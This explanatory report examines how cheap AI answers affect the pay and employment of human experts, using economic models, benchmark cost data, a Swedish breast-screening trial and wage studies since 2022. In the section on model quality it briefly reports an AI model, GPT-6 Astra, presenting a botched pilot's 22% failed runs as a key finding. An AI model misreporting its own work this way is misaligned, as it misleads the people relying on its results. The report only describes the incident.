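# The value of human expertise when AI answers are cheap

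## Two reasons human expertise could become worth more

Expertise is the ability to do a valued task that most people cannot do without long training or practice. Lawyers, doctors, engineers and accountants have been able to charge for it partly because their knowledge was hard to get. AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude now answer many of the same questions for cents, and economists disagree about how this affects what experts can charge. Expertise might lose its value, like mental arithmetic, which few employers pay for now that machines do it, or it might become worth more because cheap answers raise the value of what only people can add to them.

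One argument that human expertise could become worth more is that people still contribute something AI does not: they choose better, catch errors, or take responsibility for the result. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh makes this argument in *In the age of AI, judgement may be Australia’s scarcest resource* (2026), an opinion article in The New Daily. He argues that accountability does not scale as information does, so the premium may move to those who frame problems, detect errors and answer for decisions that go wrong. The other argument is that buyers value human involvement for its own sake, even when the product is no better.

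Either reason can hold without the other. An AI that designed better houses than any architect would end the architect's advantage in ability, yet some clients might still want a person to draw the plans. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built an experimental market to test the two reasons separately. People who designed computer games with an AI coding agent competed against an AI that designed games alone. Some consumers did not know who had designed each game, so the difference in what they would pay for the two kinds of game measured the difference in quality. Other consumers did know, and any extra they offered for the human's game would have measured a taste for human work. The experiment found support for neither reason. It covered only one product, which buyers played for about a minute, so it leaves much unknown about law or medicine.

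### How cheap and how good the answers are

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests, here of mathematics, science and games of skill). That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At the end of January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

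These figures hold performance fixed, and a client who wants the best answer available pays more. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on one index of hard benchmarks. That cost is small compared with a professional's fee, but not negligible.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and that its gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Epoch AI tested models more strictly by giving them its own staff's work and grading the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the best models met 65% of the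 requirements, and that every task would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a setting so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of those models met the standard.

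So people still add something, at least in that office, but the margin is shrinking. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the test because a model already did it acceptably most of the time.

Most studies of AI's effects on work and pay measured weaker models than these. Even Conlon and Schwardmann, who ran their market between July and September 2026, used Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Findings that people outperformed AI at a task may therefore be out of date already, while findings that AI outperformed people probably hold more strongly now. Buyers' tastes are harder to predict, because people who learned to distrust AI from poor early products may or may not change their minds.

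### Substitutes, complements and scarcity

Two goods are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, as with butter and margarine. They are complements if the fall raises demand instead, as with printers and ink. The optimistic case about ability depends on AI substituting for part of what an expert does and complementing the rest.

*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Digitopoly, 2016), an early statement of this argument, splits a decision into parts, including prediction and judgement. In medicine, prediction covers the diagnosis, and judgement covers the conversation about how the patient feels about a treatment's risks and side effects. Machine prediction substitutes for human prediction, which loses value, but demand for judgement rises because judgement complements prediction. *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment* (Agrawal,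 Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) adds that a lower price for prediction leads people to make more decisions, each of which involves judgement.

The same three economists soon qualified the argument. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) used a formal model to show that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers the return to others. In their later model, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, AI tools substitute for skill in carrying out a task. The tools in that model always complement the ability to spot an opportunity to start or improve something, but they may or may not complement other kinds of judgement.

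*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that rival accounts of what AI makes scarce define "judgement" differently. Here it means deciding what to do when rules and data do not settle the matter, including deciding whether an answer can be relied on.

Sellers of a complement gain only when its supply cannot easily grow to meet new demand. Ink is a complement to printers, but if anyone could make it, its price would stay near the cost of production however many printers people bought. Economists use the term "scarcity value" for the excess of price over cost that results from limited supply. Experts often have scarcity value because training a new one takes years. The amount of new demand depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent.

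### A report that costs $1,000

If a report takes an expert eight hours of drafting and two of judgement, at $100 an hour, the client pays $1,000. Now suppose AI takes over the drafting. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), so a 100,000-token draft would cost $4, little enough to ignore. If experts compete with one another, the price of the report falls to $200, the cost of the two remaining hours.

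Let *e* stand for the elasticity, and assume that it stays the same over the whole fall in price. Cutting the price to one-fifth multiplies the number of reports sold by 5^*e*. Each report needs one-fifth of the expert time it used to, so total expert hours change by a factor of 5^*e* ÷ 5, or 5^(*e*−1). Total hours stay level or rise only if *e* is at least 1. The table starts from a market of 100 reports a year, which employs 1,000 expert hours. Its last column shows what the hourly rate would become if the same experts kept working 1,000 hours and the rate adjusted until clients bought all of them.

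| Elasticity | Reports sold at $200 | Expert hours at $100 an hour | Hourly rate if hours stay at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 224 | 447 | $20 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,000 | $100 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | $224 |

Before AI, 200 of the 1,000 hours went on judgement. At the $100 rate, that number rises in every row, and even in the first it more than doubles to 447. The prediction that cheap AI raises demand for judgement therefore holds in this example, but experts can still lose more than half their work. A company that must buy one audit a year will not buy five just because audits get cheaper, so its elasticity of demand is close to zero. Small firms that now sign contracts without legal review might buy many reviews if they were cheaper.

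Real markets would land between the last two columns, since experts leave a trade before its rate falls to $20 and newcomers arrive when it reaches $224. How many newcomers can do the remaining work depends on which tasks AI took over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have a model of this question, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sums up as whether automation removed the most or the least expert part of the job.

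If AI can also do the judgement as well as the expert for $27 (roughly the cost of one of Fable 5.2's benchmark tasks), a client who cares only about the report will pay the expert no more than $27 for those two hours, or $13.50 an hour. If AI's cost falls 13-fold over the next year, that ceiling drops to about $2 for the two hours. Elastic demand no longer helps experts, because clients can buy a thousand times as many reports without needing an expert for any of them. A human-made premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the same product because a person made it, can raise the fee above AI's price. A client who would pay $50 more for a human decision raises the ceiling from $27 to $77.

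Economists have worked out this ceiling for whole economies. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wage of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI as long as employers use both. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a world where AI can do all work. A worker's wage there is at most *A* × *C*, where *C* is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work that person can do, and *A* is the output that a unit of computing power yields elsewhere. Wages stay above zero because computing power has other uses, and on average they end up higher than before. But they stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

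Restrepo answers the objection that some work needs a human touch by imagining a tireless AI therapist who matches the best in the world, and asking whether anyone would insist on a human instead. In the model, AI can make up for any lack of human touch with more computing power. That is fair for warmth or attentiveness, which are qualities of the service, but it doesn't cover clients who specifically want a human therapist, because more computing power can't make an AI human.

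### When the buyer cannot judge the answer

The $27 ceiling assumes that the client knows the AI's judgement is as good as the expert's, but often the client cannot know this. A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives finance, medicine and law as prominent examples. A patient who recovers, for instance, rarely learns whether the treatment was necessary. Sellers can overcharge or provide too little service, so in simple theory these markets should work badly. According to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), they often work better than the theory predicts, partly because human experts are more honest than narrow self-interest would suggest and partly because customers trust them.

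This could give experts a source of income even as the price of answers falls. If a plausible report costs $4 and a client cannot tell whether it is sound, the client may pay someone who can. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task keeps falling with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls slowly if at all. Income should then move towards those who can check AI's output and insure against its failures.

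Two things could stop that income from reaching human experts. First, checking can be needed without anyone paying for it. In the same theory, firms find it profitable to deploy unverified work and leave others to bear the risk. Second, a company can take responsibility without employing a professional to sign each report, by selling AI output with a guarantee and including the expected losses in the price. Sellers might also compete on honesty, since *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* raises the possibility of attracting customers by disclosing what an AI adviser is instructed to pursue.

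Lovén (2026) goes further in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, arguing that judgement itself becomes abundant, while legitimacy and reliable evidence that a claim is true become scarce. Legitimacy would be scarce because a community will accept only so many delegated decisions before it stops treating an institution's rulings as authoritative. On this view, a human judge could stay valuable even if they were no better than a machine at deciding cases. Their value would come from people's acceptance of the ruling, which is closer to a preference for human involvement than to an advantage in skill.

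### Three premia that can move apart

People cite three price gaps as evidence that expertise is gaining or losing value. The skill premium is the pay gap between more and less educated workers, usually graduates and non-graduates. The experience premium is the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay in the same occupation. The human-made premium concerns the price of a product rather than wages.

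A rise in one is weak evidence about the others. Suppose half the workers in an occupation are senior graduates earning $80,000 and half are junior graduates earning $50,000, while non-graduates elsewhere earn $40,000. The experience premium is 60%, and the skill premium, the average gap between graduates and non-graduates, is 62.5%. If AI then does much of the junior work, junior pay might fall to $40,000 while senior pay rises to $84,000. The experience premium would rise to 110% and the skill premium would fall to 55%. Most of the rise in the experience premium would come from the fall in junior pay, since the premium would have reached 100% even if senior pay had stayed at $80,000.

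The premium for human-made work may not raise wages at all. A gallery can charge more for a painting because a person painted it, but if many painters are competing to show their work there, none of them can demand a larger share of the price.

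## How automating part of a job changes the value of the rest

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models how automating part of a job changes who can do the rest. Automating the easy parts leaves harder work that fewer people qualify for, so pay rises. Automating the hard parts lets more people qualify, so pay falls.

### Who can do what is left

In the model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker in it must do all of them. Tasks are placed on a scale from 0 to 1 by the expertise they require, and workers are placed on the same scale by the expertise they have. A worker with expertise *e* can do only tasks at or below *e*. Every occupation includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which any worker can do but machines cannot. Machines can do all other tasks up to a level *I*, which rises as automation advances.

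Let *φ* (phi) stand for the level of an occupation's hardest task. A person is qualified for the occupation if

max(*e*, *I*) ≥ *φ*

In other words, either the worker or the machines must be able to do the hardest task. The share of the bundle that machines do is

*α* = min(*φ*, *I*) ÷ [*φ* + *θ*(1 − *φ*)]

where *θ* (theta) sets how much generic work there is. The occupation's output *Q* depends on its number of workers *L* and its stock of machinery *K*, with *A* as a measure of overall productivity:

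*Q* = *A* × *L*^(1 − *α*) × *K*^*α*

The wage *w* is then

*w* = [(1 − *α*) × *Y* × (*η* ÷ *r*)^(*α*(*λ* − 1)) ÷ *L*]^(1 ÷ (*λ* − *α*(*λ* − 1)))

*Y* is the economy's total output, *r* is the rent on a unit of machinery, and *η* (eta) is the productivity of machinery relative to labour. *λ* (lambda) measures how readily buyers switch between occupations' services when prices change. It is above 1 by assumption, so buyers spend more in total on a service when it gets cheaper.

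Automation affects the wage in three ways. First, it lowers pay by shrinking 1 − *α* as machines take over tasks. Second, it raises pay through the term with *η* ÷ *r*, because workers with good machines produce more. The model assumes machines are productive enough for this gain to outweigh the loss from the smaller 1 − *α*. Third, automation lowers pay if it lets new people into the occupation, which increases *L*.

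Suppose *θ* is 1.5 and an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6, so half of its tasks are generic. When *I* is 0.3, machines do a quarter of the tasks, and the 40% of workers with expertise of at least 0.6 are qualified. As *I* rises towards 0.6, the same 40% remain qualified and their pay rises. Once *I* reaches 0.6, machines can do the hardest task, and everyone is qualified. If the number of workers then doubled and *λ* were 4, pay would fall by 24%, other things equal. In the full model, pay falls to the wage in every other occupation that needs no expertise.

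Experts' pay therefore keeps rising until automation reaches their hardest task, so a rising wage is no evidence that a job is safe.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks lost mainly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson estimate what happened to each group, with pay adjusted for inflation:

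| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, so employers paid more for their expertise but bought less of it. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. Multiplying pay by employment gives a rough estimate of each occupation's total earnings. By that measure, accounting clerks together earned about 5% less per hour in 2018 than in 1980, and inventory clerks earned more than twice as much.

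Accounting clerks' employment may also have fallen because software made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer of them, as happens when demand is inelastic. Autor and Thompson call this plausible, though their model rules it out by assuming that *λ* is above 1. In the model, an occupation that loses only its easier tasks keeps the same number of workers and shrinks only relative to others, so the model alone can't account for a 32% fall. Average pay may have risen partly because the less skilled clerks left. Autor and Thompson tried to separate that effect from higher pay for the same workers, but their data were not precise enough.

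The order in which machines take over tasks also matters. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay that applies the model to AI, Autor and Thompson give the example of Amazon's warehouses. Software first took over most of the thinking, which opened the work to more people. Robots may now take over the simpler physical tasks, leaving fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

### Measuring expertise by rare words

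To test the model on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of how much expertise a task demands. They used the vocabulary of official job descriptions, reasoning that specialists coin short words for things that outsiders rarely discuss. They treated a word as a sign of expertise if it is rare in general reading and appears mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" qualifies because it nearly always comes from economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it doesn't qualify because it appears in many fields. Each task's score is the average for the words that describe it, and each occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

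The method gives some odd scores. Making beds scores very low, as expected, but operating punch-card machines scores extremely high, perhaps because the words are unusual. Descriptions of executives' work use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", and among managers, higher scores went with lower pay. Across all occupations, though, the scores track pay well. A score one standard deviation higher (a common measure of spread) went with about 18% higher pay in 1980 and 36% in 2018. Among occupations with similarly educated workers, the differences were about 14% in 1980 and 18% in 2018.

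Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations, using a language model to match tasks that were the same but worded differently. Proofreaders, for instance, no longer had to place proof and copy side by side on a reading board. That task had a very low expertise score, so the average expertise of their work rose without it.

With the number of tasks held constant, if an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew about 1.8% more than other occupations' pay, and its employment grew about 5% less. When the number of tasks grew by 10%, pay rose by about 3% and employment by about 14%. This supports the model's distinction between extra tasks, which increase the demand for workers, and harder tasks, which limit the supply. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation in pay growth that other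 factors leave unexplained.

These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also looked for evidence of cause and effect. Routine tasks fell from 50% of all tasks in 1977 to 32% in 2018, and they calculated how each occupation's score would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. In lecture slides also titled *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) contrast accounting clerks with payroll clerks, two occupations that ranked close together in pay in 1980. In the calculation, losing routine tasks raises the accounting clerks' score by about two standard deviations and lowers the payroll clerks' score by about the same amount.

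Across occupations, these predicted changes matched later changes in pay. They showed no clear link to employment until Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators, so the evidence on pay is firmer than the evidence on jobs. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the four occupations contradict their model's assumption that every job keeps some work machines cannot do. If AI can take over entire jobs, what happened to telephone operators may be a better guide to its effects than what happened to either group of clerks.

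### The same task in a junior's and a senior's job

Older software could follow only explicit rules, so it took over tasks that rely on codified knowledge, which people can write down. It mostly couldn't do tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down. According to Autor and Thompson, AI can learn both kinds of knowledge from examples, so experts can no longer assume that tacit knowledge will protect them from automation. They suggest asking which of a job's tasks AI will do, and whether those tasks are expert or inexpert.

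Automating a task can raise pay for some people in a profession and lower it for others. Writing basic code is routine for a senior software engineer but is the most expert thing many junior engineers do. In the model, when AI can write basic code, senior engineers become more productive and their pay rises. Junior pay falls because more people can do junior jobs. Autor and Thompson expect that junior employment might grow, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field.

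The early data do not support that last prediction. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, cites payroll records that show employment of early-career workers falling in jobs more exposed to AI. One possible reason is that AI leaves too little of the junior job for a newcomer to do. Autor and Thompson's estimates cannot test the prediction, because they compare occupations rather than juniors and seniors within an occupation.

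Autor and Thompson apply the same reasoning to diagnosis, one of doctors' most expert tasks. If AI can diagnose well, doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants may take on more of the work and earn more. But even with an excellent diagnostic tool, they cannot compete with doctors if the law allows only doctors to diagnose, and Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to defend that restriction.

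### What AI took over in breast screening

In a large Swedish trial, AI took over part of radiologists' work. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a system in which an AI program scored each image for risk. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, the highest risk. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

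The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening by radiologists working with AI or by pairs of radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the pairs. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI support cut the reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false alarms. Women in the AI group also had slightly fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76; HealthDay, 2026), but that difference was not statistically significant.

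Reading mammograms is expert work, and AI took over many of the second readings, but a radiologist still read every image. The remaining work still required a radiologist's training, so the trial gives no reason to expect the fall in pay that the model predicts when expert tasks disappear. AI reduced the number of expert hours each mammogram needed, and the effect on radiologists' pay depends on whether there is other demand for their time. A screening programme invites a set group of women, so needing fewer hours per mammogram will not by itself lead to many more mammograms. But radiologists are in short supply, and in comments published by the medical news site AJMC, Gommers suggested that they could turn to other clinical tasks and shorten patients' waiting times.

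Having one radiologist read each image instead of two can cut the workload by at most half, and the trial came close to that limit. Any further large reduction would require letting AI clear some images alone, which the trial did not test. The case for this depends partly on how many cancers AI ranks as low risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of a screening model, the version number used in the Swedish trial, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. But it did no better on interval cancers, giving only about 45% of them the top score. If AI did clear images alone, many radiologists would no longer do screening, and the economic model's prediction for their pay would depend on whether their other tasks required more or less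 expertise than screening.

### If AI needs nobody's help

In one of two possible futures that Autor and Thompson describe, AI creates new kinds of expert work that nobody can yet picture. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Even in that future, many of today's experts could lose out, because new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose skills have become obsolete. Autor and Thompson doubt that displaced radiologists will become AI researchers.

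In the other future, AI does every task better, faster and more cheaply than people, and human labour loses its scarcity value. Beachfront land and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing valuable to sell. This scenario assumes that AI has no limits, so it can do even the generic tasks that the model reserves for people. Autor and Thompson do not say how likely it is. They are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

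In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero even then, because computing power remains valuable. Garicano examines when this stops being true, using a model in which people and AI solve problems and what each earns depends on what is scarce. If there are more valuable problems than computers to work on them, computing power has a price, and people earn money by saving some of that computing power. If there is so much computing power that some sits idle, its price falls to zero. People's earnings then depend on whether AI is autonomous, meaning that it can solve a problem without human involvement.

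If AI is autonomous and some computers sit idle, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. People who know more still handle the problems it cannot solve, but their number shrinks as it improves. If AI is not autonomous, every problem needs a person, so everyone has work and all income goes to labour. Experts are still needed, but they lose much of their wage premium because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a capable, free AI to help.

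Radiology is Garicano's example of AI that is not autonomous. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", yet demand and pay for radiologists have since reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to unpredictable cases and legal liability, which keep a person involved. That explains why radiologists have work, but in the model their premium should still shrink. The premium may have survived because hospitals need a qualified radiologist, not just anyone with a good AI program, to take responsibility.

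Garicano also shows how computing power could stay scarce even if AI is autonomous. Businesses can create new problems for AI to solve, but someone must package each one by specifying the task, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of those it attempts, so an attempt is worth $80 on average. If packaging costs $30, businesses keep creating problems until the price of the computing power for one attempt reaches $50. If packaging costs $90, they create none, and computing power can become free. Making packaging cheaper, whether through AI or by other means, makes more problems worth creating and so keeps computing power scarce. But this scarcity guarantees only that wages stay above zero, and we can infer little from it about whether experts will earn more than anyone else.

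### Easy questions to AI, hard ones to people

A more hopeful idea is that experts will move to the questions that are hardest for AI. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models this by placing questions on a line around one known answer, with harder questions further away. Routine workers extrapolate from what is known, and the value of their answers falls steadily with distance, reaching zero at *q*. "Geniuses", whether human or AI, can work out a new answer to any question, at a cost that grows with the square of the distance.

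If a perfect answer is worth 1, an answer at distance *d* is worth 1 − *d* ÷ *q* from a routine worker, 1 − *h* × *d*² from a human genius and 1 − *a* × *d*² from an AI. *h* and *a* measure how quickly the value of an answer falls with distance for the genius and the AI. The table applies these formulas to a question worth $1,000, with *q* at 0.4, *h* at 2 and *a* at 3. The furthest questions are at a distance of 0.5.

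| Distance | Routine worker | AI | Human genius | Human's lead over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $750 | $970 | $980 | $10 |
| 0.2 | $500 | $880 | $920 | $40 |
| 0.4 | $0 | $520 | $680 | $160 |
| 0.5 | $0 | $250 | $500 | $250 |

A manager decides who answers each question. Human geniuses are scarce and AI is unlimited, so the manager gives the geniuses the furthest questions, where their lead over AI is greatest. Routine workers keep their usual questions at first because organisations are slow to change, but in the long run AI replaces them completely if *a* is no more than 1 ÷ *q*², which is 6.25 here. By assumption, *q* is less than 0.5, so any AI that can usefully answer the furthest questions meets this condition.

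Agrawal and colleagues model who does which work and leave out pay, but the table suggests that even the best experts could lose some of their premium. Before AI, a human genius was worth $680 more than a routine worker on a question at distance 0.4. With AI available, the genius is worth at most $250 more than the alternative, even on the furthest questions. Experts could still gain if the hardest questions were worth far more than the others, but the model gives every question the same value.

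The model also assumes that AI never becomes better than the best people, so *a* never falls below *h*. If it did, the human lead would disappear at every distance at once. Catalini and colleagues instead expect the frontier of human work to retreat as AI improves, so experts would keep their lead only as long as they could keep moving to harder questions.

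## Pay and employment by experience, seniority and education since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most studies of AI's effects on pay and jobs compare occupations with more and less AI exposure before and after that date. Exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. These comparisons measure only relative changes. If pay rises by 10% in less exposed occupations and by 5% in more exposed ones, the difference counts as a fall in pay in the more exposed ones.

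By this measure, young and junior workers in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse since 2022. It is much less clear whether experienced workers have gained.

### Jobs where experience pays

If AI replaces codified knowledge but not tacit knowledge, exposure to AI should harm pay least in occupations that reward experience most. Davis tested this on 205 American occupations in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026). Exposure on its own had no relationship with an occupation's wage growth since autumn 2022. Davis then calculated each occupation's experience premium from official estimates of entry-level and experienced pay. The median premium was 40%, with premiums under 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners and over 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

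The regression lets the effect of exposure vary with the premium:

*g* = *a* + *b* × *E* + *c* × (*E* × *P*)

Here *g* is wage growth since 2022, *E* is AI exposure in standard deviations, and *P* is the experience premium in per cent. One standard deviation more exposure changes wage growth by *b* + *c* × *P*. That change is −0.28 percentage points at a premium of zero, so *b* is −0.28. It is −0.05 at the median premium of 40%, so *c* is 0.23 ÷ 40, or 0.00575. The effect of exposure is therefore zero at a premium of 0.28 ÷ 0.00575, or about 49%, though rounding in the published figures could move this by about a percentage point. Above that premium, more exposure goes with faster wage growth. For occupations at the 90th percentile of the premium, the difference is 0.2 percentage points per standard deviation.

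The estimated effect is negative for more than half of the occupations, which are below the break-even point. The effects are small compared with the 2.2 points by which average wage growth exceeded its pre-pandemic trend. They are also uncertain, though the evidence is stronger for losses in occupations where experience adds little to pay than for gains where it adds a lot. According to Davis, the 90% confidence interval (a range of effects that fit the data) is clearly negative at a premium of zero and clearly includes zero at the median premium. For occupations with high premia, Davis says only that a positive effect is likely.

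Davis concludes that returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations, but the regression doesn't test this directly, because it explains growth in an occupation's overall pay rather than the gap between its senior and junior workers. Davis also mentions adding only the combined term, *E* × *P*. If the regression doesn't include the premium as a separate term, part of *c* may reflect faster wage growth in high-premium occupations for reasons unrelated to AI.

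### Starting pay by rank

In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) studied pay by rank within firms in American knowledge industries, such as finance, information and professional services. They used a government survey of pay by occupation and industry, which runs to 2025, and data to June 2026 from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles online CVs and job advertisements.

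In the government survey, median hourly pay in jobs at the 90th percentile of AI exposure fell by 4.9% by 2025 relative to jobs at the 10th percentile. The same comparison in the Revelio data shows advertised pay falling by 8.7% and starting pay by 10.8% by 2026. Pay for new posts probably fell further because it responds faster to the market than the pay of people already employed.

These percentages come from a regression on an exposure score that runs from 0 to 1. If *β* is the effect on the logarithm of pay of moving from 0 to 1, the percentage change across a gap in exposure is

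100 × [exp(*β* × gap) − 1]

For starting pay in 2026, *β* is −0.266 and the gap between the two percentiles is about 0.43, which gives −10.8%.

Starting pay fell by about 7.5% in junior posts and 3.2% in mid-level posts. The estimated 1.8% fall in senior posts was not statistically significant. Pay fell for junior workers, defined by rank rather than age, in every age group, and the largest estimated fall was for those over 40. Long experience seems to have given little protection to people still in junior posts.

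The 10.8% fall for all new posts is larger than the fall at any of the three ranks. Either the mix of new posts shifted towards lower-paid ones, or the regressions by rank use different samples and weights. An earlier draft, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), compared exposed firms with unexposed ones and found that the falls for junior and mid-level workers were nearly equal, at 6.3% and 5.9%. So the size of the difference between ranks depends on the method.

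Interest rates and remote work are the main rival explanations, because both affected office jobs at about the same time as AI. Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm and year, so a rise in interest rates that affected the whole firm equally would cancel out. They also controlled for how often each occupation's job advertisements had offered remote work before ChatGPT. Dropping that control barely changed the result for starting pay. Changes in new workers' education, experience and demographics also explained little of the fall.

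The choice of weights matters more, changing the estimate more than threefold. For the government survey, Azar and colleagues weighted some occupations more heavily to make those with high and low exposure more comparable. With those weights, *β* averages −0.078 over the years after ChatGPT, a fall of about 4.6% between the two percentiles. Without them, it averages −0.021, a fall of about 1.3% for the same gap in exposure. Both estimates are statistically significant.

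Employment in jobs more exposed to AI did not fall significantly, but the rate at which workers left for another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29%. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, also found that job-finding and job-switching fell more among highly exposed workers than among others.

A worker with fewer outside offers is in a weaker position to ask for more money. Azar and colleagues measured this with the separation elasticity, the percentage by which departures fall when pay rises by one per cent. Among the most exposed fifth of jobs, it fell from about 5.2 before ChatGPT to 2.9 afterwards. In a standard model of wage-setting, the amount by which a worker's contribution to revenue exceeds their pay, as a share of pay, is

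1 ÷ (2 × separation elasticity)

That share would have risen from about 10% to 17%. Azar and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it means an expert's pay could fall even if their expertise were worth as much to the employer as before.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The largest changes in employment are among the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100).

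Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go. Exposed occupations as a whole can still look stable because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the workers in the data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. They separated occupations where Claude mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do tasks themselves. A one-standard-deviation increase in the first kind of use was associated with about 10% lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25. The same increase in the second kind had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with 2.4% higher growth at ages 41 to 49.

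*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations, using data on about 281,000 American firms. It counts a firm as having adopted generative AI if the firm had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. In the six quarters from early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopting firms than at other firms since 2015, and this trend did not change.

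Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter also showed a fall of about 9%, so a shock that affected both equally, such as a bad year for sales, can't explain it. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks AI can do became rarer in adopters' job advertisements for junior posts but not for senior ones. They found little sign of senior tasks moving into junior jobs, as might happen if AI opened expert work to newcomers.

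Adopting firms are larger than average, and some firms counted as non-adopters surely have staff who use AI on their own initiative. The comparison also can't show how many junior jobs the whole economy lost, because people the adopters didn't hire may have found work elsewhere.

### What else changed in 2022

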